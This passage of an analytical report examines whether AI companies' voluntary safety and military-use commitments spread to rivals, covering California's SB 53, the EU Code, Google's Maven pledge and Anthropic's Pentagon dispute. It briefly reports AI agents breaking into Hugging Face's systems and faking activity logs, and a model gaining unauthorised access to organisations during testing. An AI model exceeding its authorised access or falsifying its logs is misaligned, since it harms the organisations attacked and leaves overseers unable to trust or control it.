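Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models might have a growing incentive to disclose less to compete. OpenAI took the other side, having urged Governor Newsom the month before to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

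Companies also split over whether to sign the EU Code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the Code's copyright rules an overreach.

xAI's signature is a poor guide to its practice, because a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave its framework a D. Meta's refusal is also ambiguous. It had published a framework of its own in February 2025, so it was evidently willing to have one but objected to letting the EU define what compliance meant. Refusing does not exempt Meta from the AI Act, which still requires it to show by other means that it has dealt with serious risks.

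The US government has been hostile to state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Federal law can override SB 53, so the duty to keep a framework could disappear even if every company thought it reasonable.

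### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as having reached the High threshold for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

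OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but agreed that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model.

Before 2026, this dispute would have been about whether a company had kept its word. Under SB 53, breaking a framework is a violation, so OpenAI could have to pay up to $1 million depending on what one sentence means. But OpenAI wrote that sentence, and it published its preferred reading at release, when that reading already suited it. The Midas Project can't take the question to court, because only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

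### The Hugging Face accident

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some faked parts of their activity logs. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

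The reason lies in the law's definitions. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the incident is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape the company's controls, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to hack, not to falsify logs, so a stricter official might have decided that the exception for tests did not apply.

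Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State officials have also turned to older laws. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned the company that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that California then demanded evidence from the company.

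### Enforcement in Europe

For the first year of the EU's rules, the Commission had few formal powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from independent experts. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedure, under which a company must give the Commission technical access to a model and the Commission may appoint outside experts to examine it.

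The Commission used these powers quickly. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the first requests for information in September. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

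By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that it was preparing to investigate both companies and might begin that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, which weakens the Commission's case. The Commission might argue instead that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the strongest of the three laws will not cover the kind of accident that led OpenAI to halt some of its training.

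### What does the legislation prove?

Supporters of the first-mover reply can cite SB 53's finding that frameworks had become best practice. By adopting them, companies had shown that they could work under such rules. The law now requires Anthropic's rivals to keep publishing frameworks even if Anthropic loses interest.

But the same finding also states that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and that California therefore needed mandatory rules. The late reports of 2025 support this view. So does Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which warned that competition might make rivals disclose less. Anthropic would not have needed to give that warning if it had been confident that rivals would keep following its example.

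Both readings are partly right. Voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a format, and the law then required what example alone had not brought about, such as a report on every covered model by the day of its release. But most of the demanding proposals that companies had not already adopted failed. California dropped compulsory audits, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Lobbying may explain much of that, but the frameworks could also have made a weaker law look adequate by giving politicians something respectable to codify. Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face accident.

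OpenAI has also changed its position on SB 53. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that the company wanted the state to expand the law's safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that OpenAI had opposed the same law a year earlier. Anthropic had publicly supported the law for most of that time, but OpenAI began supporting it only after its own agents had attacked another company.

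## Did rivals follow Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI weapons?

In June 2018, Google voluntarily promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Microsoft and Amazon, its main competitors for government cloud contracts, did not make the same promise. Google withdrew its promise in February 2025.

### What Google supplied to Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video its drones collected. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed Google's part in the project in March 2018. The department wanted software that could detect vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories, and track people as they came and went.

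Google told reporters that it was supplying open-source machine-learning tools to help detect objects in unclassified images. It said the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". This understated Google's involvement. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that a letter from Google's employees implied the company was also lending its expertise and engineers, and an internal timeline supports this. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's engineers worked continually with the military to improve the product, and in October 2017 a team visited an air base to meet the analysts who would use it.

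The leaked emails also show what Google hoped to earn. It had won the work over competitors including Amazon, in what a member of its defence sales team called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". Google would receive $15 million over the first 18 months, and its sales staff expected spending on the programme to grow to $250 million a year. They also described Maven as directly related to a much larger cloud contract that the Pentagon was about to award. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, later told employees that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million.

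eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, by early April 2018. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Greene gave in on 1 June and told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. By then more than 4,000 people had signed and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

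### What the pledge ruled out

Six days later, Google published a set of AI principles, which included four classes of application that it would not pursue:

| What Google ruled out | What it left open |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Risky projects whose benefits Google believed substantially outweighed the risks |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone do so | Software with another main purpose that soldiers also use in combat |
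| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Surveillance within those norms, which Google did not define |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Military technology with a lawful purpose |

Google's employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but the company banned only weapons. Google said it would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018) was sceptical of the pledge from the first day in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

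It was unclear whether the principles prohibited Project Maven. Its software could find a lorry in drone footage, which does not itself injure anyone, but an officer might use that information to choose a target. Google had described the technology as non-offensive. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that General Chris Donahue, whose troops later used Maven to pass possible Russian targets to Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system.

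The principles also contained a mild form of the argument that if Google didn't provide a technology, someone else would. In assessing a possible use of its technology, Google would consider whether the technology was "unique or more generally available" and whether the company was providing a general-purpose tool or building something custom-made.

Within a year of the pledge, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on ordinary Google cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. Google therefore stopped writing software for the Pentagon's drones but could still rent computers to the company that replaced it.

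The pledge still constrained Google. Its sales team had wanted Maven to grow, and the new principles would have made it very hard to sell the military a system designed to pick out people to attack.

### Who did the work after Google left

Kraus reports that when Google's contract ended, the military kept the company's algorithms and had a different company maintain them. This lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its work on Maven.

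Larger suppliers also won contracts:

| Supplier | Known contracts after Google's exit | Link to Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $30 million in subcontracts, starting in 2019 | Inferred from related contracts |
| Amazon | $20 million in subcontracts, starting in 2020 | Inferred from related contracts |
| Palantir, a data-analysis company | $91.2 million from September 2020 to November 2022, then $13 million in 2023 | Stated by the Pentagon |

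Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, found the Microsoft and Amazon subcontracts in government records. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* reports that these awards did not mention Maven. But they came through ECS Federal, the intermediary Google had used, and other subcontracts under the same deals did name the project. Poulson also said the Pentagon had asked the two companies for technology similar to what Google had planned to build.

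Palantir benefited most. Its business with the Pentagon had appeared to be winding down, and one person who worked on Maven told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) oversimplifies by presenting the company as filling the gap that Google had left. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023) questions whether Palantir took over from Google, since the records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon were still doing. Palantir had also begun working on a different part of Maven, the platform that displays its data, while Google was still under contract.

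Microsoft had also helped with Project Maven in its early days, and Amazon was already running some of the project's computing in 2017. Google's departure gave both companies a chance to expand their work, but neither had previously held back from it.

One member of the Maven team thought Google's exit made a large difference to what the military could do, whereas the someone-else argument implies it would make none. He argued that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. He had a stake in the project, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. But Kraus also calls the affair a major setback for Maven. Google may therefore have slowed the project for a while, although delaying a military technology can also do harm, as the team member argued.

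### The competition for the Pentagon's cloud

The larger contract was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to store and process the Pentagon's data. Google withdrew from the competition on 8 October 2018. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. Google also thought the Pentagon should divide the work among several companies instead of choosing one.

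Microsoft took the opposite position 18 days later. In *Microsoft response*, Smith (2018), the company's president, wrote that the people who defend the United States should have "the nation's best technology, including from Microsoft". He confirmed that Microsoft had bid for JEDI. He accepted that AI raised serious questions about weapons, but argued that a company that left the market would have less influence over the answers. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said at a conference the same month that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

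Both companies had therefore considered and publicly rejected Google's kind of restraint. Smith's argument is also the reverse of the first-mover reply, because he expected a company to shape how the military used AI by taking part rather than by refusing.

Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, but Amazon challenged the decision in court and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. The Pentagon planned to choose several suppliers for the replacement contract, and Google decided to compete. Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021) quotes Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene, acknowledging that "not every Googler will agree with this decision". Kurian argued that Google should serve the government where the work fitted its principles. The new contract divided the work into separate orders, so Google could decline those it objected to.

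In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud computing contract. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms* that the Pentagon expected the network to serve as a backbone for modern war operations. Google's pledge was still in force, but the principal purpose of storing and processing data for an army is not to injure people. By early 2023, Google had also won a small contract to supply AI for processing aerial imagery to the Pentagon and the Army National Guard. Poulson, who discovered the contract, could not tell whether they would use the AI in combat.

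### What the pledge cost Google

Giving up Maven probably cost Google more than the $15 million in its first contract, since its salespeople expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year. But they made that forecast while celebrating a new deal, and Google would have had to keep winning the work. Even $250 million would have been only about 0.2% of the 2017 sales of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google also decided to leave Maven before it published its principles, so it was conceding to employees rather than following its own rule.

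JEDI is a better example of costly compliance, because Google cited the principles when it withdrew. But Google might not have won the contract anyway. Firstpost noted that the government had provisionally certified Google to handle data needing only "moderate" security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier reported that defence analysts thought dropping Maven would weaken Google's case. Even a 5% chance of winning $10 billion, for example, would be worth an average of $500 million in revenue, but because Google also had a certification problem, it is impossible to say how much of that it gave up because of the pledge.

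### Did any developer adopt a similar ban?

OpenAI had a ban that was stricter than Google's in one respect. Biddle (2024), in *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. This wording seemed to exclude working with armed forces altogether, which Google had promised to continue doing.

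OpenAI may not have been imitating Google. Its wording does not resemble Google's, and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has its own reasons to avoid an association with war. The ban was also part of a list of rules for customers, which OpenAI could edit without much notice. On 10 January 2024 it deleted the words "military and warfare". The Decoder compared the two versions and found that OpenAI still prohibited people from using its service to harm others, for example by developing weapons. An OpenAI spokesperson said the change was part of a wider effort to make the rules clearer, but would not say whether the ban on harming others covered all military use.

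OpenAI gave Army Technology a more specific reason. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and the old policy left unclear whether such projects were allowed. This work began before OpenAI removed the ban, which suggests that the ban had not been much of an obstacle.

Meta's licence for Llama also prohibited military uses, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. The same month, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon.

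At least two developers had therefore adopted bans similar in form to Google's pledge, though they may not have taken the idea from Google. Neither ban lasted long once the developer wanted defence work. By the end of 2024, Google was the only one of these four companies with a prominent public promise not to build weapons, although OpenAI still barred its customers from using its models to develop them.

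### Why Google dropped the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of prohibited applications, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It replaced these bans with a description of how it would make decisions. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Google said it would use due diligence to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of law and human rights.

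Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained Google's new approach in a blog post that did not mention the old promises. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes them as writing that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should create AI that "supports national security". This applies the someone-else argument to countries, implying that less democratic states would take the lead if companies like Google held back.

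The Stern Center called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and asked Google to justify the change and describe its safeguards in detail. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC urged the company to honour its earlier commitments and put preventing harm before profit. Both organisations campaign on these issues, but comparing Google's old and new principles shows that the company gave up a prohibition.

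Google dropped its pledge two weeks after Donald Trump became president. He had quickly cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety, so critics linked Google's decision to the new administration. That may explain the timing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all moved towards defence work in 2024, under President Biden. Google was the last of the four to move, so it looks more like a leader that gave way to its rivals than one whose norm spread to them. The companies may also have been responding separately to the same demand, since the military wanted language models that had barely existed in 2018.

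### Lost contracts or a staff revolt?

Suppose the Pentagon will spend $250 million a year on a project whatever happens, and five companies are equally likely to get the work. Each can expect $50 million a year. If one withdraws, the other four can expect $62.5 million each, and if three more withdraw, the last company gets all $250 million. Each refusal therefore increases the revenue that the next company would give up by refusing. Delaying a model has the opposite effect, because a company loses less by delaying when others have already delayed.

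Rivals did not follow Google partly because they had more government business to protect. The money from Maven itself was too little to matter much to Microsoft or Amazon, but they already dominated the wider government business that Google was trying to break into. Matching Google's pledge might have damaged relationships they had spent years building, and the Pentagon would still have been free to hire Oracle or Palantir.

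Google also made its pledge in response to a staff revolt, which its rivals did not face to the same degree. Staff pressure explains Google's behaviour very well, because employees asked for a written policy in April and got one in June, but it explains Microsoft's less convincingly. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) reported that a group of Microsoft employees had published a letter urging the company not to bid for JEDI and saying that many of them did not want their work used for waging war. Microsoft kept its bid and offered to help people who objected move to other projects. Nothing suggests that this protest was as large as Google's, so a larger one might have succeeded, but Microsoft would still have had much more defence business to lose than Google.

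OpenAI's experience also favours the commercial explanation. The company banned military use without a staff revolt. The ban was easy to maintain while OpenAI had little defence work, and the company removed it when that work grew.

The revolt does help explain why Google's pledge did not last. A promise a company makes to satisfy its employees depends on their remaining able to cause trouble, and Google's employees became less able to do so. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google responded by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs across the industry had also weakened their position. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful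 purpose", about 1,000 people eventually signed a letter of protest, roughly a quarter as many as in 2018, and Google defended the deal.

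## Did rivals adopt the limits Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon?

OpenAI adopted them in part. On 27 February 2026, the US government blacklisted Anthropic after it insisted on two limits to the military's use of Claude. That night, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract that it said contained both limits. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had rejected. By May, six other companies had accepted similar terms.

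### What Anthropic refused to sign

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Shortly before Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any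 lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current AI is not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

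Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. This was a customer's version of the argument that if one developer refuses, someone else will agree. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

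### The penalty and the two court cases

President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it affected customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

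The Pentagon applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. It won one and lost the other:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A procurement law covering national security systems | A supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Early ruling | Suspended the penalties on 26 March | Refused to suspend the label on 8 April |
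| Main decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Court's view of the motive | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The courts also saw the security risk differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude after delivering it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges in Washington cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Government lawyers had made a related argument in the California case, calling AI models too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026).

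The label under the 2018 law still stands, so the military and its contractors may not use Claude for the work the label covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

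### What OpenAI's contract allows

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. These public commitments go further than Anthropic's two limits, but the contract clauses OpenAI quoted are narrower.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's system independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not apply if no such rule exists, and the Pentagon writes the Department policy itself. The contract also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive, but describes it as requiring rigorous testing of such systems before deployment, which is not a ban. The third red line has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already need a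 person's approval under law, regulation or policy.

The original text on surveillance required the Pentagon to follow the Constitution and existing intelligence law, and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It did not settle whether records bought from a data broker counted as private, or how much constraint monitoring would need.

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement on 2 March. The new text prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data. Amodei had given almost the same example four days earlier. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

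The amendment still begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", and it covers only intentional surveillance. These invented cases show how the texts differ:

| Proposed use | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's original contract | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy location records on millions of Americans and list everyone who attended a protest | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
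| Search foreigners' messages, picking up some Americans' replies by accident | Probably allowed | Allowed if the search follows existing law | Probably allowed |
| Let the model choose and attack vehicles where no rule requires human control | Forbidden | Not forbidden by the weapons clause | Not forbidden by the weapons clause |

According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, the contract's restrictions reflected existing law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new legal standards. Anthropic saw this as the problem, and Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff on 27 February. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He had also written it before the amendment, when his company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to a competitor.

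In response to the worry that the government might change the rules, OpenAI said later changes would not loosen its limits because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today. The quoted clauses only partly support this, since they give a date for the weapons directive but not for "applicable law" or "Department policy."

### Are OpenAI's limits easier to enforce?

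OpenAI argues that technical safeguards protect its limits better than a contract alone. It keeps its models in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. It runs its own safety filters, which it can update, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work with the government. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

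Anthropic's approach can reasonably be criticized because its limits on military use were hard to enforce. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. If an official had ignored the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out.

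OpenAI's safeguards have gaps too. A weapon with a good data link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud. Filters also need rules about what to block, and if OpenAI blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful, the two would have the same dispute Anthropic had with the Pentagon. Since the work is classified, outsiders cannot check how the filters perform.

But if OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had, because OpenAI can update the filters around its models while the military is using them. The Pentagon had justified Anthropic's label partly by warning that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It is hard to believe, then, that a supplier's technical control was the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic.

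### What the other companies signed

xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification before Anthropic refused, according to a source who spoke to Axios. Google agreed to similar wording in late April, a little over a year after it dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI, a smaller company that builds AI for classified work. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms* counted seven in all, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. All seven agreements permit "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Defence officials said the terms gave them wide leeway to use AI in secret combat operations, including to help with targeting. They also wanted to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations".

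OpenAI's amended contract restricts surveillance, so The Next Web oversimplified when it wrote that none of the seven companies had Anthropic's restrictions in its terms. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but there is no public sign that any of the others adopted its limits. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, and Microsoft and Amazon mainly supply cloud computing, so they had less reason to write rules for a model. Among the developers that compete most directly with Claude, OpenAI adopted a version of Anthropic's limits, while Google and xAI are known only to have accepted the Pentagon's wording.

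### How much did the refusal change?

The evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI is unusually direct. OpenAI compared its contract with Anthropic's by name and answered the objections in Amodei's statement one at a time. No new law came between the refusal and the amendment, which addressed the gap Amodei had described.

OpenAI probably did not get the idea of limits from Anthropic. Executives at OpenAI and Google already shared some of Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI's rules for customers had long prohibited weapons development. Anthropic's refusal more likely pushed OpenAI to put its limits in writing and then tighten them. OpenAI's staff may have added to the pressure, since employees there and at Google were urging their bosses to stand with Anthropic. Some later filed a court brief supporting it. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain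 risk, but it still took the Pentagon work.

The Pentagon needed several months to replace Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations against Anthropic and is not a neutral source. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the changeover, with its two limits in place. Its refusal to drop them therefore delayed the switch to looser terms for some classified work, but did not prevent it.

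This is the clearest case of costly compliance so far, although the lost contract was a small part of the cost. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. The Next Web put Anthropic's annual revenue at roughly $30 billion in May, so the contract would be about 0.3% of that. Anthropic told the California court that the penalties, if they all took effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the label, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

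The Next Web reported that Anthropic's valuation had risen from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion in May, and called the commercial damage so far negligible. The government made a similar argument in court, but Lin replied that Anthropic had been doing well because her injunction had suspended the penalties, so its success did not show the penalties were harmless.

### Criticism of Anthropic's own military work

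The two limits Anthropic defended were exceptions to a large military business. Its rules for the Pentagon already allowed offensive hacking, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Michael's account of the changeover shows that the military had used Claude in Maven, the project Google had left. The military also used Claude in the US raid targeting Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the raid, but Anthropic denied this.

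Anthropic's surveillance ban protects only Americans. Its weapons ban rests on the unreliability of current models, so the company could drop it as models improve without contradicting itself. OpenAI complained that other laboratories had reduced their models' safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record partly supports this in Anthropic's case, because Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, had a monitoring system that could not block anything.

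Supporters of the Pentagon think Anthropic asked for too much. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country fights. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but it does not explain why the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from customers with no connection to the military.

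### When a customer punishes restraint

A company that turns down a contract normally loses only that contract. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and $2 billion from other businesses that also supply the Pentagon. If refusing the Pentagon's terms brings a 30% chance that all those businesses must stop buying from it, the expected cost of refusing rises from $100 million to $700 million. If the courts limit the penalty to direct military work, and that work makes up 5% of the $2 billion, the expected cost is $130 million.

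The litigation therefore also matters to Anthropic's rivals. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic wins, companies will risk less by refusing, but rivals will still be able to take the work.

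What other companies learn from the case depends partly on which court was right about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, and thought the government might well have made a deal quietly. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth finalised the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. If Lin is right, a developer would be safer keeping its limits private. But rivals, recruits and journalists can respond only to restraint they know about, so the government would be punishing the publicity that the first-mover reply relies on.

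If the appeals court is right, Anthropic's refusal alone was enough for the Pentagon to exclude it. Rivals would then do better to accept the Pentagon's wording and negotiate whatever limits they can within it, as OpenAI did. Imitating Anthropic in this way can still achieve something, as the surveillance amendment did, but the Pentagon decides how far the limits go.

The Pentagon's power to punish also depends on having other suppliers. Even after blacklisting Anthropic, the government kept discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos. If OpenAI and Google had refused the same terms before the deadline, the threat against Anthropic would have been much weaker. But xAI was already willing to sign, so the Pentagon would still have had a supplier.

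## Did rivals follow Anthropic in withholding models that are good at hacking?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI also restricts its strongest hacking models, but it had opened its programme for approved users two months before Anthropic's announcement.

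### Who could use Mythos Preview, and why

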